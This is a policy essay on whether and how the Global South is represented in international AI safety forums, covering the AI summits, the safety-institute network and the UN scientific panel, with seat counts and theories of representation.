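# Who Represents the Global South in International AI Safety Forums, and Whom They Represent

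## The forums, the label "Global South" and the meaning of representation

International forums on AI safety are the summits, expert panels and official networks in which governments and specialists discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and what to do about them. The first AI summit took place in Britain in 2023. The term "Global South" usually refers to Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Governments, researchers and organisations from these regions now take part in most of the forums, but it takes separate evidence to show whether anyone there acts for the people of those regions.

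Adji Bousso Dieng is one of forty members of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists her under Senegal and as an assistant professor at Princeton, in the United States. According to Princeton University's *Two Computer Scientists Named to U.N. Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, she took her degrees in Paris, at Cornell and at Columbia, and worked as a research scientist at Google DeepMind from 2020 to 2025. Formally, she does not represent Senegal, Africa or her branch of computer science, because panel members serve in a personal capacity, not for a government or an employer. Yet the UN counts her when it says that the panel includes people from all five of its regions.

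In *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, Ismael Kherroubi Garcia (2026), who co-leads a network on responsible AI, counted the panel's members again by where they are based, and Africa's total fell from eight to three. He doesn't treat this as a plain loss, since someone who moves abroad does not stop being Senegalese or Nigerian and may bring wider experience to the work. That is a fair point about what a person knows, but it doesn't settle whether anyone in Senegal asked Dieng to speak for them or could ask her to stop.

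### The forums and what they can decide

The AI summits started at Bletchley Park in 2023 and moved to Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Geneva will host the next summit on 21–22 June 2027, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). A summit typically ends in a declaration that governments may endorse. The New Delhi declaration consists of voluntary principles, as CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) reported, and a revised draft on file at the Council of the EU (2026) includes the words "voluntary and non-binding". The version on the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) page opens in the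 name of "the participants from countries and international organizations", a modest and accurate description of who was speaking.

**The network of safety institutes** connects government bodies that test advanced AI models. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain's AI Security Institute lists ten members, including Kenya, and describes the network's first completed guidance document in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is advice for outside evaluators on how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable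 and draw out what a model can do, and no developer has to follow it.

**The International AI Safety Report** grew out of the Bletchley summit. Independent experts led by Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also co-chairs the UN panel, summarise the research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how to reduce them. Participating governments nominate an advisory group. The second edition appeared in February 2026 and recommends no particular policy.

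**The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** originated in the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its forty experts serve three-year terms and produce one annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Lennon and Mohamed point out in *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* that the panel sets no rules and enforces no standards.

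**The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance** is a yearly meeting of up to two days, at which the panel presents its report. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 and meets next in New York on 3–4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. All member states may attend, and the United Nations advertised the first session with "every country has a seat at the table". Its output is a summary by the two co-chairs. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue are also to hold consultations among governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which then feed into a review of the Compact. The Assembly confined both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI.

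So none of the five forums can bind a state or stop a company from releasing a model. They have influence because they choose the wording of documents, decide which dangers count as established and which tests count as sound, and start other bodies, as Bletchley did with the safety report. A participant who only attends has little influence over any of this, and less than one who helps with the drafting.

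### Three lists of the Global South

"Global South" is a contested label for lower- and middle-income countries, most of them former colonies. No treaty or UN body maintains an official list. The UN allocates seats through five regional groups (African, Asia-Pacific, Eastern European, Latin American and Caribbean, Western European and Others), which the UN's *Groups of Member States* describes as a means of fair geographical distribution. These groups don't separate North from South. Japan and Bangladesh, for example, both belong to Asia-Pacific. Anyone who wants to count Southern participants therefore needs a list from another source, and there are three obvious options.

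Membership of the Group of 77 is the most political definition of the Global South. Seventy-seven developing countries founded the group in 1964 to bargain together on economic questions. It now reports 134 members and says that it serves "the countries of the South". Members do not have to be poor. The membership lists published by the Convention on Biological Diversity and the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) both include Singapore, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Countries can also leave, as South Korea did after it joined the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, in 1996. The group lists China as a member, but China does not consider itself one and prefers the formula "G77+China", as TRENDS Research & Advisory's *G77+China Summit in Cuba and its Global Implications* explains.

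Defining the Global South by income gives a different list. Every July the World Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income per person, and analysts often treat everything below "high income" as the South. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) covers 218 economies and shows that a country can change group because its statistics were revised, even if little else has changed. Jordan moved up because its statisticians revised the national accounts and raised their estimate of the economy's size by nearly 10%. Togo moved up mainly because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7%, which raised income per person. Neither country reached the high-income group, but a similar revision could move a country into it, and so out of the Global South on this definition. The income list also includes Albania, Serbia and Ukraine, which hardly anyone means by the term.

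The table compares the two lists for some countries that matter in AI forums. Its income groups come from *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a copy of the Bank's list published by ACPE, an American accreditor of pharmacy schools. The copy is out of date for the six countries that changed income group this year, but none of them is in the table.

| Country | Group of 77 | World Bank income group |
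|---|---|---|
| India | Member | Lower middle |
| Kenya | Member | Lower middle |
| China | On the group's list, but does not regard itself as a member | Upper middle |
| Mexico, Türkiye | Not members | Upper middle |
| Singapore | Member | High |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | Members | High |
| Uruguay | Member, and chair for 2026 | High |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | Member | High |
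| South Korea | Former member | High |

The last list consists of the countries that describe themselves as part of the Global South. China's president, Xi Jinping, called his country a member in a speech that his commerce minister, Wang Wentao, read out for him at a business forum in Johannesburg in August 2023. Seven months earlier, India had held its first Voice of Global South Summit and had not invited China. Members of the World Trade Organization similarly declare for themselves whether they are "developing". In a July 2019 memorandum, the White House complained that Singapore, Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates did so while ranking among the ten richest economies per head. "Developing" does not mean quite the same as "Southern", but in both cases self-description shows which group a government wants to belong to.

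Because of these differences, a count of Southern participants means little unless readers know which list it is based on. If the South means the members of the Group of 77, the network of safety institutes has two Southern members, Kenya and Singapore, and the United Arab Emirates will be the second Southern host of an AI summit. If the South is defined by income, Kenya is the network's only Southern member and the United Arab Emirates does not count as a Southern host. The Dialogue must have one co-chair from a developing country and one from a developed country, but its co-chairs for 2027 come from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, both of which the World Bank classes as high-income.

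Many authors prefer "Global Majority" to "Global South". Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, apply it to countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and "where communities have been racialized into ethnic minority groupings". This definition emphasises how others have treated people more than national income. Okolo and Raji include China, as well as Chile and Mexico, which are both OECD members. But they implicitly exclude South Korea, because they cite the summits led by Britain, South Korea and France as evidence that Global Majority leadership was missing.

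### What it means to represent someone

Even with an agreed list of Global South countries, a Senegalese name on a panel would not establish whom that panelist represents. The standard concepts for analyzing representation come from the American political theorist Hanna Pitkin. *The Concept of Representation* (1967) starts from the word's literal meaning, making present something that is in fact absent, and argues that rival theorists had each described one part of representation and mistaken it for the whole.

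*Authorisation* is the act that gives someone the right to speak for others. For example, a foreign ministry gives an official a letter of credentials that entitles her to speak for the state in Geneva. On one view, authorisation is all that representation requires. Pitkin found the purest form of this view in Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, and objected that it leaves no room for representing people badly, since anything an authorised official does counts as representation.

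On the *accountability* view, a senator represents voters because they can vote her out at the end of her term. Pitkin's objection is much the same, that a rule about how a mandate ends doesn't specify what the senator should do in the meantime.

*Descriptive representation* means resembling the people represented. An assembly represents a nation in this sense if it includes farmers, women and minorities in proportion to their share of the population, and a panel represents Africa if enough Africans sit on it. Resemblance can bring in knowledge that would otherwise be missing. But Pitkin observed that representatives can't be held to account for whom they resemble, because resemblance isn't something they do.

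*Symbolic representation* depends on people believing that something represents them. A flag stands for a country because people take it to, and a president on a summit stage may do the same for citizens at home who feel that their country has gained international recognition, even if the president says nothing useful about AI. Pitkin was wary of symbolic representation because a leader can manufacture that feeling.

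Pitkin saw *substantive representation* as the heart of political representation, and defined it as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". A Swiss delegate who pressed for safety tests in Wolof because Senegalese users had asked for them would be acting for Senegalese people in that respect, while a Senegalese delegate who ignored the request would not. Pitkin allowed representatives to depart from what people want, provided they can give a good reason in terms of those people's own interests. Okolo and Raji's demand is for this kind of representation. They want Global Majority countries to have a significant part in originating agreements, and they reject inclusion that amounts to a place on the sidelines or a signature under a text that others have drafted.

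Pitkin's scheme fits parliaments best, because everyone knows who the voters are. But unelected people, such as professors, heads of charities and company staff, do much of the talking at AI forums. The British political theorist Michael Saward wrote about such cases in his article "The Representative Claim" (2006) and a book of the same name (2010). He thought Pitkin too readily assumed that the represented already exist as a group with settled interests. For Saward, representation begins with a claim that has five parts. A *maker* presents a *subject* to an *audience* as standing for an *object*, which is a picture of some group. The *referent* is the actual people in that group. In his simple example, a member of parliament (maker) offers herself (subject) to her constituents (audience) as the embodiment of her constituency's interests (object). The referent is the constituency as it really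 is, with all its disagreements.

In these terms, the UN is the maker of the claim about its panel, the forty members are the subject, "all five of the UN's regions" is the object, and some eight billion people are the referent. Dieng need not have claimed to speak for anyone, because others make the claim about her. The first audience was the General Assembly, where a speaker for the United States complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel, as the Inquirer reported. Saward expects such responses, since audiences are free to accept, contest or ignore claims. But he also held that a claim's democratic standing depends on whether the people it is about accept it. The US objection doesn't show whether they do, and people in Dakar had no occasion to accept or reject the claim.

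### Four tests

The theories lead to four questions for any participant, from a minister to a volunteer. None is about likeness or symbolism, because a list of names or a photograph already shows both.

1. **Who chose this participant?** This is Pitkin's authorisation. In Dieng's case the Secretary-General drew up a list from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies. The General Assembly then approved the forty by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, as Danish (2026), in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, records. States could nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General had to give those nominations due consideration. Beyond that, Senegal's formal say was one vote in the Assembly.

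2. **Who can remove them?** A government can recall its delegate overnight. The UN General Assembly requires panel members to keep disclosing their conflicts of interest, but its resolution contains no procedure for dismissing one. For three years a member answers mainly to her own conscience and her colleagues' opinion. That protects a scientist from a bullying ministry, and it equally leaves people at home without a lever.

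3. **Who pays them?** Pitkin did not single money out, but a funder who can stop paying holds a sanction, so this is accountability by another door. Dieng's employer is Princeton, and she won a fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, a private American funder, in 2022. Living in the South does not remove the question. IDRC's *AI for Development research partners appointed to the UN’s new expert panel* reports that three panel members are research partners in a programme that Canada's development research agency runs with Britain's foreign ministry. Such money proves no influence by itself. It shows where to look.

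4. **Whose interests do their positions serve?** This is substantive representation, and it is the hardest of the four to check, since it needs evidence both of what the participant argued for and of what people at home want or need. Occasionally a participant makes it easy. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US member of the network of safety institutes, said that its institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. With an expert panel it is much harder, because forty people put their names to one report and an outsider can rarely tell which of them argued for which sentence.

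## How countries get a seat

A country can get a seat in an AI forum because a host government invites it, the existing members admit it, or it belongs to the United Nations and needs no permission. How it gets in largely determines what it can do there. Most seats allow a government to listen and then sign a finished text. Far fewer allow it to help draft the text, and only membership of the UN General Assembly gives it a vote.

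### Invitation by a host

Britain chose which countries to invite to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The announcement by the UK government (2023) called them "leading AI nations", a description that fits the United States and China but hardly fits Rwanda. It also stressed that the countries came "from across the globe", so regional spread evidently counted too. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 states and the European Union. Governments that Britain did not invite had no rule under which to claim a seat, but they could still sign the declaration later, as New Zealand did in October 2024.

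On the first day of the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten states and the EU held a smaller meeting and issued a short text, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). The network of safety institutes grew out of this statement. Singapore was the only Group of 77 member among the ten states, all of which the World Bank classes as high-income. The next day 27 states, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed a longer ministerial statement. They agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risk, such as a model's ability to help someone build a chemical weapon, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. China joined the discussions but did not sign.

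Participants from more than 100 countries attended the Paris summit in February 2025, and 58 states signed the final statement. The lists from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) and in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) agree on all 58, and both add the EU and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60 signatories. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 61, which is one too many. The United States and Britain attended but declined to sign, as the German broadcaster DW (2025) reported. Both still had a seat in Paris, so a Southern state's absence from a list of signatories does not show that it lacked one.

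A much smaller working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months before the summit, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* by the group's Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier. The group's job was to map the needs of AI governance and find points of agreement. This was not quite the same as drafting the declaration, but it offered more influence than signing it on the last day.

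The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft of the New Delhi declaration that the Council's secretariat sent to a working party of member states. It opens with "participants from (number) countries", with the number still blank, so EU governments could read the wording before the host knew who would endorse it. How far Southern governments shaped that wording is a separate question from how many of them later endorsed it, and from who could get into the summit's various rooms.

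### Membership of a club

A club's existing members decide who joins. The network of safety institutes was formally meant to connect governments' AI safety institutes "and similar institutions", according to *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), which the American research group IAPS published before the network's first meeting. In practice, the network's members were nearly the same as the Seoul leaders' group. The differences IAPS noted were that Kenya had joined and that Germany and Italy took part only through the EU.

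NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* credits the American institute with founding the network in November 2024. The ten members, counting the EU as one, haven't changed since. In December 2025 the UK government described them as "representing major global economies". Kenya doesn't fit that description, and companies don't build the most advanced models there. It was probably included partly to have an African member, but no stated criterion explains why Kenya got in and Nigeria or South Africa didn't.

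A seat in the network lets a government take part in joint testing and help write guidance. Kenya has joined tests in several languages, including Swahili, but there is less evidence that it has helped draft guidance. After the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute) credited three follow-up papers to named members. Singapore wrote on how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it, Canada on what evaluators should disclose, and France on what to prioritize when money, staff and computing power are short. Kenya appears only in the list of members, but so do Japan and Australia, so its absence from the credits is weak evidence of a lesser role. Kenya also represents only itself in the network. The African Union Commission, which could claim a mandate from the continent's governments, signed in Paris but is not a member.

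India is conspicuously absent from the network. It endorsed the texts of all four summits, co-chaired the one in Paris and hosted the one in New Delhi, where, according to UK AISI, the network planned to meet. In August 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that an Indian institute would supply expertise and make Indian testing compatible with that of foreign markets. India announced an institute in January 2025, but AISI's 2026 list of members still omits India. The list doesn't show whether other members turned India away, India never asked to join, or it prefers to stay out.

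The New Delhi declaration shows what India was willing to endorse as host. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) welcomes a "Trusted AI Commons", a voluntary pool of tools, benchmarks and good practice "that all can access". The commons partly overlaps with the network's guidance but doesn't require membership. India is also willing to join membership groups. On 20 February 2026, the day after the summit's leaders' gathering, it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for AI hardware, according to Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (2026).

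The OECD is older and has a more formal admission process. It reviews a candidate's laws and policies, and all existing members must agree to admit it. Non-members can adhere to its 2019 AI principles, as Brazil and Egypt have, but they are accepting a text that others negotiated. Okolo and Raji complain that the OECD's principles, and those of the Global Partnership on AI, now merged into the OECD's work, are gaining influence without the involvement of most Global Majority countries.

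### A seat by right

Membership is the only criterion for a seat at the UN, so no host or committee can exclude a member state. A UN seat also allows a country to do more than a summit seat does, because member states can propose, negotiate and vote on resolutions. In 2024, the United States proposed a resolution on AI for sustainable development. The EU diplomatic service's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* lists 54 other co-sponsors, including Liberia, which has endorsed none of the four summit texts.

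Costa Rica's case is more striking. Sweden Abroad's *Joint Nordic Statement* (2025) records that Costa Rica and Spain led the 2025 negotiations that set up the UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Every UN member would have to agree on the text. Yet Costa Rica had signed nothing at the Bletchley, Seoul or Paris AI summits, either because the hosts had left it out or because it had chosen not to take part.

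However, countries have their vote in the General Assembly. The Dialogue has nothing to vote on, because it produces a summary by two co-chairs. A small foreign ministry may also be unable to use all its rights. Even the five Nordic countries, which are wealthy, had one Swedish ambassador speak for all of them in the 2025 consultations.

### The lists side by side

The table below counts only states, not the EU or other organisations. It treats members of the Group of 77, including China, as "Southern". The Southern shares would be a little lower without China.

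| Forum | Way in | States | Group of 77 | African states | What the figure records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Invitation | 28 | 12 (43%) | 3 | Attended and endorsed |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Invitation | 27 | 10 (37%) | 3 | Signed |
| Paris, 2025 | Invitation | 58 | 17 (29%) | 7 | Signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Invitation | 90 | 42 (47%) | 12 | Endorsed |
| Institute network, 2026 | Admission by members | 9 | 2 (22%) | 1 | Belong |
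| UN Global Dialogue | Right | 193 | 133 (69%) | 54 | May attend |

The number of Southern signatories can grow without the South being better represented. Paris had seven more Southern signatories than Seoul, but a smaller Southern share, because most of the newcomers were European. Both the number and the share rose in New Delhi, but Nigeria, which had endorsed the three earlier texts, did not sign there, and neither did South Africa, which had signed in Paris. Fiji is the only Pacific island state on any of the four summit lists.

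Accounts of New Delhi give different numbers of endorsers, mostly because they counted on different days and mixed states with organisations. The first official total of 88 consisted of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). The lists identify the organisations as the EU and IFAD, the UN's fund for agricultural development. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, which made 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Embassy of India in Belgrade lists 89 names, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, apparently from the few days in between. Colombia brought the foreign ministry's list to 92.

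CADE's phrase "more than 90 countries and international organisations" is correct for the final list, but "more than 90 countries" is not, because the list has exactly 90. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) puts attendance at about 118 countries, so more than twenty attended without endorsing the declaration.

Attendance at the Dialogue's first session in Geneva is reported as either 163 delegations or "nearly 170" states. The second figure looks like a generous rounding of something close to the first. The exact figure is safer to use, though a delegation need not represent a member state, because observers such as the Holy See also send them. On either figure, more than four-fifths of the UN's members probably attended, far more than at any summit. Neither figure is comparable to the 90 endorsers in New Delhi, because both measure attendance and the Geneva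 session had no declaration to sign.

### Counting the Bletchley list

How Southern was the first summit? The Bletchley list is short enough to show how far each choice of definition moves the answer.

Twelve of the 28 states are on the Group of 77's list: Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. If "Southern" instead means below the World Bank's high-income line, the count is ten, because Chile, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the Emirates drop out and Türkiye and Ukraine come in. Only eight countries meet both definitions.

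Population is the obvious standard to compare the seats with. The shares below are rounded and come from estimates in the UN's *World Population Prospects* (2024). The rows without India and China exclude both countries from the seats, the South and the world total.

| Definition of the South | Southern seats | Share of seats | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 with China | 12 of 28 | 43% | about 80% |
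| The same, without India and China | 10 of 26 | 38% | about 68% |
| Below high income | 10 of 28 | 36% | about 83% |
| The same, without India and China | 8 of 26 | 31% | about 73% |

In every row, the South's share of seats is far below its share of population, by about 30 to 47 percentage points. The gap looks smaller without India and China, because each had one seat for some 1.4 billion people, and no meeting of states could give them seats in proportion to their populations.

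India and China have the opposite effect on the share of Southerners whose own government was in the room. By the Group of 77 definition, that share is about 60%, because so many Southerners live in those two countries. Excluding both countries, it is about 27%. A British official could truthfully have said that the governments of most Southerners attended, although 122 of the group's 134 members did not.

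Representation can also be fairly measured by counting states instead of population. The UN gives seats to states, and Group of 77 members make up 69% of its membership. Bletchley's 43% is 26 points below that. The size of the gap therefore depends on the standard, but the Global South is underrepresented by either one.

### Seven states in everything, 118 in nothing

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the 39 experts on the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, contains the best-known figure on exclusion. It found that 118 states, mainly in the Global South, had taken part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven states had taken part in all of them. The initiatives were the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a statement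 by G7 ministers, and the texts from the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

One of the seven initiatives belonged to the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, so no more than seven states could have appeared in all of them. The count of seven therefore largely reflects which initiatives were chosen, though the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* promotes France as one of the seven countries in all the main mechanisms. The 118 countries in none of the initiatives are a more telling figure, because several of the initiatives had fairly broad membership and most UN members still weren't in any. However, the list left out regional efforts, so a state with no part in the seven might well have worked on the African Union's continental AI strategy.

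When the Paris and New Delhi texts are added to the comparison, about thirty of the 118 countries have now taken part in at least one initiative, including Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Nepal and Tanzania. About 88 are still in none. The number of countries in every initiative falls from seven to five, because the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris. Across the four summits alone, 97 of the UN's 193 members have endorsed at least one text.

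This has widened participation, but in places where adding a country requires the least from existing participants. Costa Rica, Guatemala and Colombia could add their names to the New Delhi declaration after the summit because it was finished, voluntary and open to anyone who agreed. The network of institutes, where members do technical work together, has not added a country since 2024.

### The case for small groups

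There are serious reasons to keep some forums small. Only a few countries have companies that build the most advanced models, so if the aim is to stop a dangerous release, an agreement among those countries' governments covers most of the problem. Each further participant adds another position to reconcile. Technical work is also easier in a small group. Ten institutes can compare how they run a test in a way that 193 delegations could not, and they can share sensitive results, such as those about cyberattacks, with less fear of a leak.

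The network's small size did not, however, make it obviously faster than the UN. It first met quickly, six months after the Seoul leaders' statement, but did not complete its first best-practice guidance until the summer of 2026. The UN adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 and by July 2026 had negotiated terms for its panel and Dialogue, appointed forty experts and held the first session. Their outputs are hard to compare, since agreeing on a test method is different work from creating an institution.

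If small groups are meant to gather the countries that produce frontier models, they should include China, but China is neither in the network nor among the Seoul signatories. Kenya and Australia are in the network. Membership in these groups reflects political friendship and convenience at least as much as technical capability. A group chosen strictly by who builds the models would contain the United States, China and very few others.

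Supporters of wider forums also argue that AI capabilities spread. Capabilities that only two or three companies have this year may be in cheaper models next year, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with enough computing power can run it. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) similarly argues that no country can regulate cross-border risks alone or escape them, and that export controls have not stopped AI from spreading. The report is largely the work of Chinese institutions, and China has an interest in weaker export controls and in a framework centred on the UN, where it has many supporters. The argument doesn't depend on China's motives, but it is weaker for a model's first months, when the model's dangers are least understood and the small group may be the one that matters.

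Compliance is also difficult, because someone has to enforce rules on the misuse of AI wherever people use it, including in countries that had no part in writing them. Okolo and Raji describe what tends to happen when governments borrow rules from elsewhere. Many countries used European data protection law as a model, and critics warned that it suited neither their economies nor their capacity to enforce it. A seat at the drafting stage lets a government say that a rule won't work at home, but it doesn't provide the inspectors needed to enforce the rule.

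Legitimacy is another reason to include more countries. People who bear a risk have a claim to some say over it, even if their country has no AI industry or expertise to offer. This is the hardest objection for defenders of small groups to answer, because it doesn't concern results. A group of five countries might produce excellent safety rules and still have no right to impose them on Bangladesh. The texts such groups produce are voluntary, but a test method can become standard practice without anyone imposing it, and by then it is too late for other countries to have a say in choosing it.

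These arguments support different designs. Diffusion and compliance are reasons to include countries with growing technical capacity or many users, while legitimacy is a reason to include every country. A sensible division would leave test methods to small groups and give all countries a say on which dangers the tests should cover, provided the small groups had to respond to the larger one, which they currently don't.

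### When the decisions move elsewhere

The question became more pressing on 25 September 2026, when the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China after a summit between presidents Trump and Xi (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange is due by November.

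Four days later Trump signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Like the summit declarations, it is voluntary, but the companies can carry it out without persuading anyone else because they own the models or, in Nvidia's case, make the chips the models run on.

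No African, Latin American or Pacific government had a seat at either. The Group of 77's list includes China, so by that list the US-China dialogue is 50% Southern, a higher share than at Bletchley or New Delhi. But hardly anyone in Nairobi or La Paz would feel represented by China's seat.

The wide forums now have little influence on the most urgent questions, such as whether a company should delay a model or how two governments warn each other about an accident. The UN Dialogue cannot decide either, and a country without leverage over Washington, Beijing or the companies can do little about them. India's entry into Pax Silica suggests that Southern governments get into narrow forums by offering something the other members want. India offered a place in the supply chain, but most Southern countries have less to offer.

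However, the narrow agreements leave gaps that their members have little reason to fill. An incident channel between two governments serves those two, and the announcement does not oblige either one to tell Ghana's government if a faulty American model disrupts hospitals there. Outside auditors will also need some idea of what makes a test sound and which harms to look for. The network, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel all produce material that could help, but it is unclear whether auditors will use it.

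Governments outside the clubs can at least use the wide forums to ask what the others have agreed. The second UN Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, about six months after the next US-China exchange is due. The other 191 member states can use it to question the US and Chinese governments, which don't have to answer.

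## How individual experts are chosen

Foreign ministries pick their own delegates, but the UN's administration did most of the choosing for the UN's independent scientific panel on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres had already narrowed the field to forty names when the General Assembly voted on 12 February 2026. The panel has a spread of nationalities, as the Assembly's rules required. No rule covers where members live or work, and the panel is much more Northern by location than by nationality.

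### From an open call to forty names

The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Applicants had to apply in English, using an online form, and send a CV of no more than three pages. The position is unpaid, which probably matters more than it seemed to at the time. When the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly in June 2026, Bengio said that most members had two or three meetings a week, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*. A professor at a rich university can usually treat those meetings as part of the job, but a lecturer with a full teaching load or a consultant who lives off contracts has to find the hours elsewhere. The General Assembly encouraged donors to pay for travel from developing countries, but made no provision for members' time.

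The applicants came from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The forty people selected have 37 nationalities, so at least a hundred countries had an applicant but no member.

The call was open to any individual, but some governments vetted applicants before they applied to the UN. In Algeria, a notice on the University of Jijel's website asked each regional conference of universities for at least seven applications, and the national research directorate for ten. The higher education ministry wanted them by 20 October so that it could validate the candidates before they applied online. The University of Setif's *Call for Applications* describes this as a "national validation step". No Algerian is on the panel. Approval by their own state was about as close to authorisation as applicants could come, but it wasn't required and didn't guarantee a place.

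Screening is the least visible step, although it accounted for most of the narrowing from 2,600 people to forty. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres called it an "independent review", but all three reviewing bodies belong to the UN system, and the same three now staff the panel's secretariat. The United Nations says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings need no UN approval, so the overlap may be harmless. But its account of the selection lists only the criteria, not how reviewers weighed expertise against geography or which of the forty members had been nominated by a government. The American complaint about a lack of transparency therefore had some basis, even if there were other reasons for it.

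Guterres announced his list on 4 February, according to IISD. Member states had eight days to review it before they voted on all forty names at once. Ukraine objected only to the expert Russia had nominated, because he helped manage a leading state-owned bank, but it abstained on the whole list, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). At the same meeting, Britain urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements.

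The bloc that speaks for most Southern governments endorsed the UN's claim about its panel. Uruguay, on behalf of the Group of 77 (2026), recognised the Secretary-General's efforts "to ensure broad geographical representation among the recommended experts" and regretted that anyone had called a vote. But this endorsement came from governments, and it accepted the UN's way of counting without question.

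### What the rules cover

In its resolution, the UN General Assembly asked for "balanced geographic representation" and allowed no more than two members with the same nationality or the same affiliation. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country, so the posts went to Bengio, of Canada, and Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist and Nobel laureate.

The limits on members per nationality and per institution have both had an effect. China, Germany and the United States each have two nationals on the panel, and Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two professors. However, an Iranian at Carnegie Mellon and a Latvian at Princeton do not count toward the American limit, so only the limit per institution restricts how many members can work in the United States.

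The resolution's nationality rule also doesn't specify which nationality counts for an expert who has two. The UN lists Rita Orji under Nigeria, while IDRC counted her as one of two Canadians on the panel, alongside Bengio. She is a citizen of both countries and works at Dalhousie University in Nova Scotia.

Members have had to disclose conflicts of interest since they applied. The Assembly required donors to make their contributions to the panel public, but it did not require members' disclosures to be public. This matters because Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce each employ a member. In June the EU asked how the panel handled such ties. Ressa described continuing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who may attend meetings or see documents. She also said that members raise any concern about undue influence among themselves. These may be good safeguards,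 but they all operate inside the panel, so outsiders cannot check them.

### The forty, counted twice

When Kherroubi Garcia recounted the panel's members by residence, three were left in Africa, while nine were in the United States and four in Britain. Over half were in Europe and North America. This count can be checked against the biographies on the United Nations' members page, which make it reasonably clear where 36 of the forty members mainly work, though a few are judgement calls. Johanna Pirker, for instance, has posts in both Munich and Graz, and Carlos Coello Coello almost certainly works in Mexico, though his entry names no employer.

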